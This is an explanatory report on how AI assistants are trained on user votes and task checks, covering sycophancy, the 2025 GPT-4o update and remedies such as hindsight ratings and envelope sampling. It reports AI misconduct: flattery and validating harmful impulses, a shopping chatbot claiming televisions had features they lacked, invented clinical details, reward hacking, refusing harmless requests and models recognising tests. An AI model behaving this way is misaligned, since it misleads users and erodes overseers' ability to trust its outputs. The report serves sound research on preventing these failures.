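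The complaints had several causes, so they don't prove that people prefer flattery to competence. The system that chose between GPT-5's faster and slower versions had failed on launch day, which Altman said made the model seem much less intelligent. Some people had built their work around GPT-4o and lost it without warning. Others used it for fiction or for company, and a higher score in software repair didn't help them. Nobody held a vote, and people who were content with GPT-5 had little reason to post about it.

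The later figures are ambiguous. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT the following month, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. This suggests that most people had moved on, although only paying users could choose it by then. With hundreds of millions of people using ChatGPT, 0.1% is still hundreds of thousands, some of whom protested again.

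Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trace both waves of complaint, one about a model that was too affirming and one about a model that was too cold, to the habit of giving everybody the same personality. Some people want a tool that follows instructions, while others want someone to think with. This explanation seems right but incomplete. A user who asks for warmth isn't necessarily asking for flattery. The episode also can't show whether the people who missed GPT-4o were better off with it. Altman wrote that week that it would be bad if people felt better after talking to ChatGPT while it nudged them away from their longer-term well-being.

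### Should users' choices be the final test?

Huang and colleagues broadly agree that votes track people's interests. They argue that models exist to serve people, so "the ultimate test is whether users prefer them", though their conclusion adds that votes alone do not define a better model. Han and colleagues at Meta argue against the usual alternative, expert annotation. Expert annotators follow guidelines that researchers wrote, so a model trained on their judgements learns what the researchers think users ought to want. Real users have different goals, circumstances and values, and they are the people the product is for.

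There are good reasons to trust users' judgment. Only the user knows whether they wanted a quick answer or a thorough one, or whether a joke cheered them up. Companies have their own interests, and a developer that can overrule users for their own good can also overrule them for worse reasons. The experts in METR's trial were more wrong than the users. And where people can see results and switch products, they will tend to correct their mistakes over time.

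The argument is strongest for repeated choices with visible results, but a vote on a single answer is not repeated and has no visible result. Han and colleagues accept part of this objection, since they describe hearts as a practical proxy and do not claim to measure satisfaction directly. Their evidence that hearts predict return visits does not show whether returning is good for the user.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, models a user with two sets of preferences, one impulsive and one reflective. Some content is "moreish", like crisps, so each piece makes the impulsive side want another, whatever the reflective side prefers. Suppose someone would, on reflection, spend 20 minutes an evening with a chatbot, but a livelier version keeps them for 40. Engagement has doubled, but if they would rather have spent the extra 20 minutes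 asleep, the product has become worse for them. The usage data look the same as if it had become better. More data of the same kind don't help, because they don't show why people stayed.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues raise a more basic objection to preferences in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). People often have no settled preference until someone asks, and they hold values that they can't place on a single scale, such as honesty and kindness to a friend. A ranking of answers also leaves out the reasons behind it. They propose that an assistant should instead meet standards suited to its role, negotiated by the people affected. We already judge doctors and accountants by such standards, and client satisfaction is only one of them.

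Both criticisms weaken the claim that choices are the final test, but neither shows that choices are worthless as evidence. Kleinberg and colleagues' model allows for products whose use matches what people want on reflection. People also have to negotiate the standards for a role, and they will bring their own preferences.

### Training for well-being

Anderson and colleagues want developers to aim directly at the user's long-term interests. They would let developers keep immediate preference as the objective for coding, summaries and similar work, but want them to offer at least one opt-in mode trained and evaluated for well-being. Users could choose between a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks a problem through with them, and a coach that challenges them. Success would mean less regret, clearer thinking or progress towards the user's own goals, and some of these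 outcomes would be measured days or weeks later.

The best argument for this is that people already judge human advisers the same way. We value a mentor who tells us an idea is bad, even if we don't enjoy hearing it. Popular advice also doesn't seem to be doing people much good. Two randomised trials of sustained conversation with AI, cited by Sharma and colleagues, found no clear long-term benefit to psychological health. In one, by Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), participants readily took a chatbot's advice on personal matters, but their well-being did not improve.

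Measurement is the weak point. Follow-up surveys are slow, many people won't answer them, and the answers concern the most private parts of their lives. A company that tracked its users' regrets would hold very sensitive information about them. Anderson and colleagues reply that developers already optimise for engagement, which also affects people's lives, and that hardly anyone audits the results. That is a fair answer to the objection about intrusion, provided that the follow-up really is voluntary, but the measurements would still be noisy because much else happens in a user's life over a month. Users who don't realise they were misled will also report no regret.

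### Principles above both signals

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a document describing how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec tells the assistant to avoid sycophancy because the assistant exists to help users, not flatter them. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, goes further. It asks that all training targets and rewards be consistent with the document and gives the document final authority where they conflict, so votes and test scores can guide training only within limits the company has already set.

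The constitution also warns that technology can serve people's impulses at the expense of their long-term interests. It accepts reliance on the assistant where the user would endorse that reliance on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may be happy never to learn how to write it, but if they have said they want to improve their own skills, they are asking for help learning as well.

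Outsiders can read and criticise written principles, unlike the weights of a reward model. Principles can also rule out lying in advance, however many thumbs up a lie would get. But a model or a person must interpret them each time they are turned into training data and grades. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy before April 2025, but OpenAI still released the flattering update because it had no test for sycophancy that could have stopped the launch. Well-meant wording can also reward bad answers, as the rubric for social harmony did when it favoured leaving users' mistakes uncorrected. And for most pairs of honest, harmless answers, principles don't determine which is more useful, so developers still need votes and tests.

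### The objection of paternalism

If a developer trains a model to put users' interests ahead of what they say they want, someone at the company has to decide what those interests are. Critics of the well-being proposal object that this imposes contested values on people who asked for help, not supervision. A lonely person may know that a chatbot is no substitute for friends and still find talking to it the best part of the evening. An adult who wants encouragement before leaving a steady job is entitled to seek it. If an assistant kept raising the risks, people would find it tiresome and switch to one that didn't.

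Anderson and colleagues reply that users should choose the mode and always be able to overrule the assistant, which should briefly justify any challenge in terms of the user's own goals. They concede that this doesn't remove the problem, since the default setting and the menu labels also steer people. They don't resolve the further difficulty that those who most need a challenge may be the least likely to ask for one. The users who were convinced of a conspiracy were seeking confirmation, and few would have switched on a coach.

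Training on votes also imposes some people's preferences on others. If most voters prefer encouragement, a user who wants plain criticism gets a model trained to encourage. The developer shapes the model too, by deciding which reactions to count and when to ask for them.

Much of the conflict eases once we separate questions of fact from questions of value. Telling a developer that the tool made them slower, or a patient that their headache needs urgent care, leaves the decision to them and helps them make it well. Withholding such information because people prefer not to hear it would be more condescending. Questions with no factual answer, such as whether to forgive a brother or end a marriage, are harder. Sharma and colleagues are wary of assistants that follow a ready-made set of good values, because an assistant that replaces the user's judgement with its own can disempower them even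 when it is meant to help. They would rather assistants helped people work out what they themselves value. In the case of the angry message, the assistant might ask what the man hopes his brother will do after reading it, and then, if he still wants to send it, help him write it.

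## How can the two signals be combined in training?

The same assistant may have to help with an angry message and then with a spreadsheet formula. Every training reward changes the same parameters, so a developer needs a way to combine checks of correctness with estimates of what people like.

### Adding the scores

The simplest way is a weighted sum:

reward = w × preference + (1 − w) × task,

where w is the share of the weight that goes to preference. Suppose a user believes something false. A correct but blunt answer scores 1 on the task and 0.2 on preference, while a wrong but agreeable answer scores 0 and 0.9.

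| Weight on preference | Correct, blunt answer | Wrong, agreeable answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| 30% | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 59% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 70% | 0.44 | 0.63 |

The two answers tie when 1 − 0.8w = 0.9w, which gives w ≈ 0.59. A 30% weight on user preference therefore looks safe, but only because a program can check which answer is correct. Without that check, both answers get the same task score, and the agreeable one scores higher overall at any positive weight.

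The same thing can happen on prompts that do have a check. GRPO, which most of the recipes below use, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If a problem is so hard that all 16 answers in a group fail, their task scores are identical and cancel out in the subtraction. Only the preference scores still differ, so the model learns to write the wrong answer people like most. The division also scales those differences back up, so a preference weight of 5% has the same effect as a weight of 100%.

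Developers can avoid this by discarding groups in which every answer fails. When NVIDIA trained instruction following for *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), it discarded groups in which every answer failed or every answer passed, but for a different reason. When the check is the only reward, the model learns nothing from a group with identical scores.

The weights also mean little unless the scores share a scale. A test returns 0 or 1, but the reward model in NVIDIA's earlier *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) gave scores with no upper or lower limit, so an answer that scored 6 on preference could outweigh any test result. Even a modest weight can do harm. Meta found that a weight of 0.3 on predicted hearts taught its assistant to say goodbye too early.

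### Correctness first, then preference

A threshold prevents a likeable wrong answer from beating a correct one. For example, a developer could set

reward = 0 if the answer fails the check,

reward = 1 + 0.1 × preference if it passes.

The blunt correct answer now scores 1.02, a warmer correct answer might score 1.09, and the agreeable wrong answer scores 0. When every answer in a group fails, they all score 0, so the model doesn't learn to make failed answers more pleasing.

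*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a reward of this kind for a model that answers questions about videos, with brevity in place of human preference. A correct answer keeps its full reward if the reasoning takes no more than 1,024 tokens. The reward then falls linearly to 95% at 4,096 tokens and stays there, so a correct answer with very long reasoning still earns more than a wrong one. This example shows that the design is practical, but not that it works better than a weighted sum.

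A threshold depends on the accuracy of its check. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are correct, and the check passes all of those plus 10% of the wrong ones. Then 7 of every 37 passing answers (19%) are wrong, and the preference reward may favour those wrong answers if they are more persuasive. Like the penalty for agreement, a threshold also requires the developer to know what a correct answer is.

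### A different reward for each kind of prompt

Since many requests have no answer key, developers use different rewards for different prompts. In the main reinforcement-learning stage for Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA sent each answer to the program or reward model that suited its prompt. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses rules and tests where they work and rubrics elsewhere. The model in training grades answers against the rubrics itself, replacing the usual reward model that outputs a single number. Reinforcement learning improves the model's grading along with its answers.

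DeepSeek says this makes the scores highly robust and requires few human annotations. But a model may approve its own errors. If it has wrongly learned that a drug is safe in pregnancy, it may write that claim and then give it full marks. A doctor's rubric that lists the danger would help, but only with dangers the doctor thought of.

The early experiments for *Nemotron-Cascade* provide the most direct evidence for matching rewards to prompts. When the team left mathematics prompts in the preference stage, the model's score on the 2025 AIME competition fell by 2%, a small drop but in the expected direction. The team then removed mathematics and competitive programming from that stage, because a reward model is less reliable on them than a program.

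The size of the reward model also mattered. The team trained reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. The smaller ones scored answers more on style than on overall quality, and assistants trained with them lost more of their Arena-Hard score when the benchmark adjusted for style. A developer who uses a smaller reward model to save money may therefore get an assistant that improves mostly in style.

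Even when the rewards are separate, training on one can affect performance on tasks covered by the other. The preference stage contained no mathematics or programming prompts, yet it improved scores on both. The team attributes this to less repetition and padding. Answers were limited to 12,000 tokens, and unfinished ones usually got low scores, so the model learned to write more concisely. But the same stage lowered the model's score on IFEval, a test of strict instructions such as word limits, partly because the qualities people like can conflict with such instructions.

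Some prompts also need more than one reward. Someone may share a business plan and ask for both encouragement and a check of the figures. If a developer treats this as ordinary chat, a warm reply that misses an error in the cash flow can earn a high reward. The developer would do better to check the arithmetic with a program and grade the rest of the reply against a rubric.

### The order of training in recent open models

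Developers must also decide when to introduce each reward during training. NVIDIA has published several recipes, which differ on this. The table includes *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's recipe for a larger model.

| Recipe | Order after fine-tuning | Where preference comes in |
|---|---|---|
| *Nemotron-Cascade* | Preference, instruction following, mathematics, code, software repair | At the start |
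| *Nemotron-Cascade 2* | Instruction following, a mix of science questions and tool use, distillation, preference, long texts, code, software repair | After distillation |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | All domains together, then specialist models, then two rounds of distillation | Mainly in a chat specialist |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (the Super model) | Checks and preference together, then specialists, then two stages of distillation | From the start, then in an alignment specialist |
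| *DeepSeek-V4* | Specialists, then distillation | Through rubrics, without a conventional reward model |

The earlier Cascade recipe put preference training before instruction-following training, and the later one reversed the order. In the later recipe, training on strict instructions made the model worse on Arena-Hard, while preference training afterwards hardly affected its instruction following, so it made sense to train instruction following first and repair chat quality later. The earlier team had suggested that a stronger reward model, one that reasons before it scores, might reduce the conflict with strict instructions, and the later team used one. But the fine-tuning data and training tasks also changed, so the comparison doesn't show that the reward model or the order made the difference. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* says that no order is best for every model.

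Other NVIDIA teams found it better to train many skills at once. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that training on 21 kinds of task together gave stable gains, while training on one kind caused severe losses on other benchmarks. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), an overview of the same model family, reports that simultaneous training was also less prone to reward hacking than training in stages. Most of the 21 kinds of task had checkable results, so these findings conflict less with Cascade's than they seem to. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes training on all tasks with checkable results together but keeping RLHF as a separate final stage, as Amazon did.

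### Combining specialists instead of scores

The latest recipes rely on distillation, in which one model learns from another. The developer trains a separate specialist for each domain, with whatever reward suits it. The main model, or student, then writes its own answers, and the specialist for that domain scores every token:

reward for a token = log(specialist's probability / student's probability).

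If the specialist gives a word a probability of 40% and the student gives it 20%, the reward is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the specialist gives it only 5% and the student still gives it 20%, the reward is about −1.39. This reward moves the student towards the specialist wherever they differ.

With this method, the alignment specialist can learn from a reward model and the software specialist from tests. The student copies each specialist on that specialist's kind of prompt, so the developer never has to add a test result to a preference score. The developer still has to choose what share of the prompts each specialist gets. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, the alignment specialist got 20% in the first stage and 30% in the second, partly to improve chat. Another 5% in the first stage and 10% in the second went to a frozen copy of the student, to limit how far the student drifted elsewhere.

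Distillation transfers some qualities better than others. On SWE-bench Verified, the student in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* closed 88% of the gap to its specialist, rising from 65.8% to 71.7%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, it closed only 17%. The team's explanation is that a specialist can only score what the student writes, so it can't teach reasoning that the student almost never attempts. Tone and manner should therefore transfer well, but bad habits, such as flattery learned by the alignment specialist, probably transfer just as easily.

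Neither user votes nor ordinary benchmark scores do much to reward a model for admitting that it doesn't know. NVIDIA trained a specialist model to decline when it was unsure, adjusting the reward during training so that it didn't decline everything. The team also included some preference training to keep the specialist's answers helpful and stop it from overfitting to the tests. After distillation, the student model's score on a test of avoiding made-up answers rose from 46.3 to 78.7.

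NVIDIA found that larger and more capable assistants were more likely to exploit weaknesses in a preference reward model, especially a smaller one. It therefore built a new reward model from the Ultra model itself.

These recipes provide less evidence about preference than their benchmark scores suggest. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) points out that most published recipes train on a mixture of datasets, so they show only what the whole mixture adds. Its researchers trained five copies of the model, each on a single dataset. Training on software tasks raised the score on SWE-bench Pro V2 from 86.9% to 92.1%. Training on single requests with complex constraints raised the score on a test of longer conversations by 8.3 points, although the training data contained no such conversations. A similar experiment with and without a preference reward would show more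 about the trade-off than another full recipe.

### Using less of the preference signal

A developer can also use preferences to choose training examples rather than as part of the reward. To collect chat examples for Ultra, NVIDIA sampled several replies to each prompt from GLM-5, an open model, and kept the one its reward model scored highest. Meta's social chatbot team used predicted user reactions in a similar way.

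Selection is safer than reinforcement learning because it limits how much the model can change. An answer must appear among the samples to be selected, so with eight samples, no answer can become more than eight times as likely. A false but charming answer that appears 1% of the time can reach at most 8%. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. If the reward model scores the charming answer one point above the alternatives and the KL penalty is weak (β = 0.1), the optimal policy gives that answer more than 99% of the time. Selection's limit also restricts good changes, and it loosens with each round, since two rounds of eight samples allow a 64-fold increase.

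Developers can also stop training on a reward early. DeepSeek used its preference reward for only the last 400 steps of R1's final stage. During distillation for Nemotron 3.5 Super, scores on some benchmarks peaked within a few steps and then declined, so NVIDIA trained the fast-improving domains mainly in a first stage of 30 steps and the slower ones in a second stage of 40. To know when to stop, a developer needs a measure independent of the reward, such as a few hundred expert-graded answers.

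Meta uses a cap of this kind, under which a new version should win no more than 65% of comparisons, as scored by the reward model. On the arena scale, 65% is a gain of about 108 points. Five successive versions could each stay within the cap and together gain about 540 points. The cap therefore does little unless the developer collects new judgements and retrains the reward model between versions.

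### Asking people after they know the outcome

All these methods accept the preference signal as it is and try to limit the harm it does. Another approach improves the signal by asking users for it later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with chatbots that advised people on shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, a customer might need a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot could see each product's features, but the customer had to ask about them.

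The researchers used a large Llama model to play the customer. In the ordinary version of training, it chose the better of two conversations as soon as they ended. In the hindsight version, it chose after finding out whether the product it had bought met the requirement. The researchers also scored how well each outcome served the customer: −1 for a purchase that missed the requirement and 0 for no purchase. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scored 0.8.

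The chatbot learned to mislead customers from immediate feedback. During training, satisfaction rose while the customer's actual benefit fell below zero. In one example, none of the televisions had 8K resolution, but the chatbot said that two did. The chatbot trained with hindsight correctly said that none did.

The researchers then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
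|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most for developers. People liked the two chatbots about equally at the end of the chat, so an A/B test of immediate satisfaction would not have revealed a problem with the misleading one.

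Hindsight helps because the chatbot can't change the outcome by describing it favourably. A simulator that doesn't see the chatbot's claims may predict the outcome wrongly, but its mistakes don't reward the chatbot for raising false hopes. This is the main reason to think trainers could use simulated outcomes instead of waiting months for real ones.

The shopping task was close to ideal for this method, though. The outcome came from a table of product features, so hindsight in effect added a correctness check to the rating. No such table exists for the angry message to a brother, so a simulator would have to predict how he would react. Hindsight looks most useful where results are clear but arrive late, as with purchases, travel plans and software that has to keep working through its first month of use.

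### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

Most remedies for sycophancy need somebody to supply the right answers. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) tried to avoid this need by using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule for surveys that Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004. The rule rewards answers that are more common than the respondents predicted.

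The researchers asked a model a true-or-false question while the user pressed for one answer, and sampled 64 replies. Each reply gave an answer and a prediction of the percentage of people who would say "true". The main part of the reward was

log(actual share of that answer / predicted share),

where the predicted share is a geometric average over the group. Suppose the user wrongly insists on "true", 60% of the replies say "false", and the predicted share of each answer is 50%. Replies that say "false" earn ln(0.6/0.5) ≈ 0.18, and replies that agree with the user earn ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ −0.22. A further term rewards accurate predictions.

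The rule can also reward agreement with the user when it should not. If 60% of the replies had agreed with the user and the predictions had stayed at 50%, agreement would have earned the 0.18. The researchers prove that agreement earns less on average in large groups, but only if the predictions account for how often the model gives in. They do not prove that training will meet this condition.

The method was tested on SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, with 100 held-out questions. A flip means that the model changes its answer when the user states an opinion.

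| Training method | Change in flips | Change in accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian Truth Serum | −19 points | +13 points |
| Without the term for accurate predictions | +24 points | −29 points |
| Only the term for accurate predictions | −14 points | +11 points |
| Robust Bayesian Truth Serum | +11 points | −13 points |
| Peer Truth Serum | −15 points | +14 points |
| Reinforcement learning with known answers | −18 points | +17 points |
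| Fine-tuning on examples with known answers | −23 points | +22 points |

The full method cut flips from 23% to 4%, about as much as a reward based on the right answers, which is impressive because the method doesn't use those answers. But the other rows suggest that nobody yet understands why it works. The term for accurate predictions achieved most of the reduction alone, even though it doesn't depend on which answer a reply gives. Without it, the model collapsed into giving one answer to everything. The robust variant failed despite having the stronger theoretical guarantee for small groups.

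The benefit also varied between models. On the same questions, the number of flips did not fall in Llama, Qwen or Gemma models of similar size, although Qwen had few to begin with. It fell in Phi-3, but the researchers had to use the right answers to choose a version that hadn't collapsed. In a separate test with five rounds of pressure, all five models held their position for longer, three of them significantly. The researchers did not repeat any of the training runs.

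Fine-tuning on known answers worked slightly better than the Bayesian Truth Serum and used about an eightieth of the computation, so the Bayesian Truth Serum makes sense only where known answers are scarce. They are scarce mostly for open-ended requests, but Mytsyk and colleagues tested only questions with fixed options. The method also rewards answers that match the model's beliefs, so it would preserve a mistake that most of the 64 replies share.

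### Choosing which answers experts should check

Expert judgement is too expensive to use on every answer, but a few expert labels can correct a cheap judge before training begins. Developers often collect those labels on typical answers from the current model. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can fail. A judge may score nearly all of the current model's answers correctly but badly overrate a rare kind of answer, which training will then make common.

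They prove that the quality lost by training on the corrected judge is at most

(s / 2) × coverage × remaining error,

where s is the strength of training. The remaining error is the variance of the corrected judge's mistakes on the kind of answers that experts labelled. Coverage is the largest ratio between how often a model that training might produce would write an answer and how often that answer appears among those chosen for labelling. If a bad answer would make up 20% of the trained model's output but only 1% of the labelled kind, the ratio is 20.

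The proposed solution, envelope sampling, chooses answers to keep the worst possible ratio as small as possible. The developer first trains a trial model on the uncorrected judge to see what the judge's mistakes encourage. Experts then label a sample of the trial model's answers, with extra weight on the rarer ones. Finally, the developer corrects the judge and trains the original model again.

In the main experiment, a small Qwen model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and another model judged how complete they were. The judge rated notes more highly when they included many vital signs, even if the Qwen model had invented them. Only 1.6% of the original model's notes had three or more invented vital signs, so a random sample of eight would include such a note about 12% of the time. The researchers had eight notes labelled, and a stronger model then used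 the labels to rewrite the judge's rubric.

| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| After training, with typical notes labelled | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| After training, with envelope sampling | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The original judge rated both trained models' notes as more complete, so its score would not have revealed the problem. Envelope sampling prevented the damage but barely improved quality over the untrained model. The labels and quality scores came from GPT-5.6 Terra, not physicians, so the experiment shows that the method can bring a weak judge closer to a stronger one.

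A test on sycophancy gave a similar result under simpler conditions. The model answered factual questions after the user had suggested a wrong answer, and a judge rewarded agreement. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time at first and 37.7% after optimisation against the judge. With 256 labels on typical answers, the error rate was still above 33%, because those answers were nearly always right and didn't reveal the judge's mistake. With 256 labels from envelope sampling, the error rate was 2.1%. But the model could choose only between the right answer and the user's, and the researchers used a formula to calculate the effect of training instead of running the training.

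The guarantee assumes that the judge is fairly close to the truth, which a developer usually can't verify. The method also requires an extra training run. Dandapanthula and colleagues found that the extra weight on rare answers was needed when the judge overrated several kinds of bad answer by different amounts. Whatever the exact formula, the practical advice is to optimise a trial model against any judge and have experts review its answers before training on that judge.

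### Matching the signal to the request

No experiment has tested all of these methods together. The pairings below are a judgement based on how each signal tends to fail.

| Request | Signal that should lead | Signal that should check it | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics or a factual question | Comparison with a known answer | Votes between correct answers | Voters often can't spot an error, but they can tell which explanation is clearer |
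| A question based on a false belief | Evidence about the belief | Ratings of tone, among replies that correct it | People who share the belief tend to prefer agreement |
| Software repair | Tests that the model can't alter | Review of a sample by maintainers | Tests miss unreadable code and unstated requirements |
| A purchase or a travel plan | Ratings after the outcome | Comparison of claims with product or booking data | Early ratings reward false hopes, and some users never discover an error |
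| Medical or legal information | A rubric by experts | Trials with ordinary users | Experts know what is correct, but users may not understand or apply it |
| Fiction, style or humour | Votes from the people who asked | A check of stated limits, such as length or form | Quality is largely a matter of taste, but instructions still count |
| Advice about a personal conflict | A rubric for honest advice that respects the user's values | Later ratings, including regret | Immediate approval rewards taking the user's side |
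| Companionship or role-play | Users' reactions across whole conversations | Safety tests and voluntary follow-up surveys | Only users know what they enjoy, but enjoyment can hide dependence |
| A potentially harmful request | Written safety rules and tests | The rate of refusing harmless requests | People seldom reward a refusal, and a model can look safe by refusing too much |

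## What should a developer do when the signals conflict before a release?

Even a developer that carefully matches rewards to requests can end up with a finished model that users like but its own experts distrust. It must then decide whether to release, repair or drop the model. The best-documented case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which came when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

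### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year. For each update, it tested many small changes separately and then combined them into a single candidate. The April candidate was meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Its changes included the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI came to believe that together they had weakened its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how separate tests can miss this. Suppose a model is equally likely to write a candid answer or a flattering one, and the main reward scores the candid answer 0.30 points higher. Each of three changes shifts the balance by 0.12 points towards flattery. With a weak KL penalty (β = 0.05), the ideal result of training would be:

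| Changes included | Lead of the candid answer | Share of candid answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 99.8% |
| One | 0.18 | 97% |
| Two | 0.06 | 77% |
| All three | −0.06 | 23% |

A team that tested each change alone would see a loss of less than three points each time and might reasonably accept it. The larger loss appears only when the changes are combined, so the combined model is the one to test. If it fails, the team can remove the changes one at a time to find out which contribute most to the loss.

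OpenAI tested the combined model, but not for flattery. The model generally did well in offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but no release test covered either. The tests that could stop a launch mainly concerned harm by malicious users, and OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an account in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the expert testers had instructions to focus on tone and style.

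The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had noticed a problem and, late that night, changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI found that, besides complimenting users excessively, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In one test that Bloomberg reported, a user posing as someone with an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

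The thumbs reward probably wasn't the only cause. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI also saw cases in which memory made the flattery worse. Its two accounts don't estimate how much each cause contributed, though the earlier one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the flattery mainly to too much focus on short-term feedback.

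OpenAI described its decision as a choice between launching the update and withholding it because of a few testers' subjective impressions. It could also have spent a few days turning those impressions into a test. For example, it could have given the old and new versions 200 messages from users with bad plans and counted how often each encouraged the plan.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised several changes to its release process. Some appear in its later system cards, the reports that developers publish on a model's tests and risks.

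| Promise | What later system cards show |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before release | The card for GPT-5, released in August 2025, included sycophancy scores |
| Let bad behaviour block a launch, even if A/B tests look good | GPT-6 Astra faced alignment tests that could block its wider use inside OpenAI |
| Improve offline tests and A/B tests | OpenAI tried GPT-5.6 Sol on real past conversations before release |
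| Measure how well models follow the Model Spec | Tests of Astra with under-18 protections cover emotional reliance and five other areas |
| Explain known limitations | OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 went beyond users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5, and that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor |

OpenAI also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and, for some launches, to let volunteers try a model early. Test scores can't show whether managers would now listen to an uneasy tester. The blocking tests for Astra are only partial evidence that OpenAI's attitude to personality has changed, because it introduced them as part of its response to the model's hacking ability.

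The sycophancy scores are more directly relevant. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model (64% lower) and 4 for its reasoning version. In early A/B tests, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users, according to Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*. The test on prepared prompts therefore predicted the change in real use fairly well. If similar automatic graders produced both sets of figures, though, they could have missed the same subtle kinds of flattery in both.

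OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also describes a test on real conversations. Researchers took past ChatGPT conversations from users who allowed this use of their data, removed the last reply and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new one. An automatic grader then checked the new replies for content that OpenAI's policies forbid. When the researchers checked the method on GPT-5.5, the simulated rates of forbidden content typically differed from the real rates by a factor of 1.2.

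The simulation predicted that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that unacceptable replies about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI released the model anyway because the rates were low and within its safety limits. It used a lenient significance test, with a 10% chance of a false alarm in each category and no correction for testing several categories. A lenient test is sensible before a release because a false alarm creates a little extra work, while a missed fault may reach millions of people.

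The same method could measure sycophancy if a developer added a grader for it. But the simulation replaces only the last reply in a conversation and keeps the earlier ones, which an older model wrote. It would therefore miss some of the flattery that builds up over a long conversation, when each agreeable reply encourages the user to go further.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also did better than Sol on the test of emotional reliance with under-18 protections, which is closer to the problem with GPT-4o. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not prove a model is reliable, partly because models may recognise that they are being tested.

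Developers are hard to compare through their system cards because each chooses its own prompts and graders. OpenAI warns that even scores from its own earlier cards are generally not comparable with new ones. Shared tests are more useful. Anthropic has released Bloom, a tool that turns a description of a behaviour into test scenarios, and *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) used an adapted version to test 37 behaviours over several turns of conversation. Yang and colleagues' test of personal choices included models from both companies, and Claude Sonnet 5 endorsed far fewer of the choices than GPT-5.6 Luna did. Neither is its developer's strongest model, so the gap may not apply to the strongest ones.

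### Finding the cause of a conflict

In the earlier example, a company has two models. Model A wins 64% of votes, but model B repairs more software faults. Before choosing, the company needs to know why people prefer A.

Adjusting for style is the easiest first step. If A's answers were one standard deviation longer than B's, the length effect that LMSYS measured would account for 43 points of A's 100-point lead. Removing that effect would lower A's expected share of votes to 58%.

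Some task scores also need to be adjusted for length, because a longer answer can satisfy more items on a rubric. On HealthBench, a test of health advice, OpenAI subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers.

| Model | Average length in characters | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
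| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |

GPT-5.1 has the highest raw score of the three and the lowest adjusted score. GPT-5.6 Sol's raw score is 7.5 points lower than GPT-5's, but the adjustment removes nearly all of that gap. A fixed rate has the same weakness as style control, so a developer should look at both the raw and adjusted scores.

The company should then split the results by type of request. Suppose that A's adjusted share is 50% on code and factual questions and 66% on personal advice and creative writing, with equal numbers of votes in each group. The two signals hardly conflict, since people prefer A for advice and creative writing and have no preference between the models for code and factual questions.

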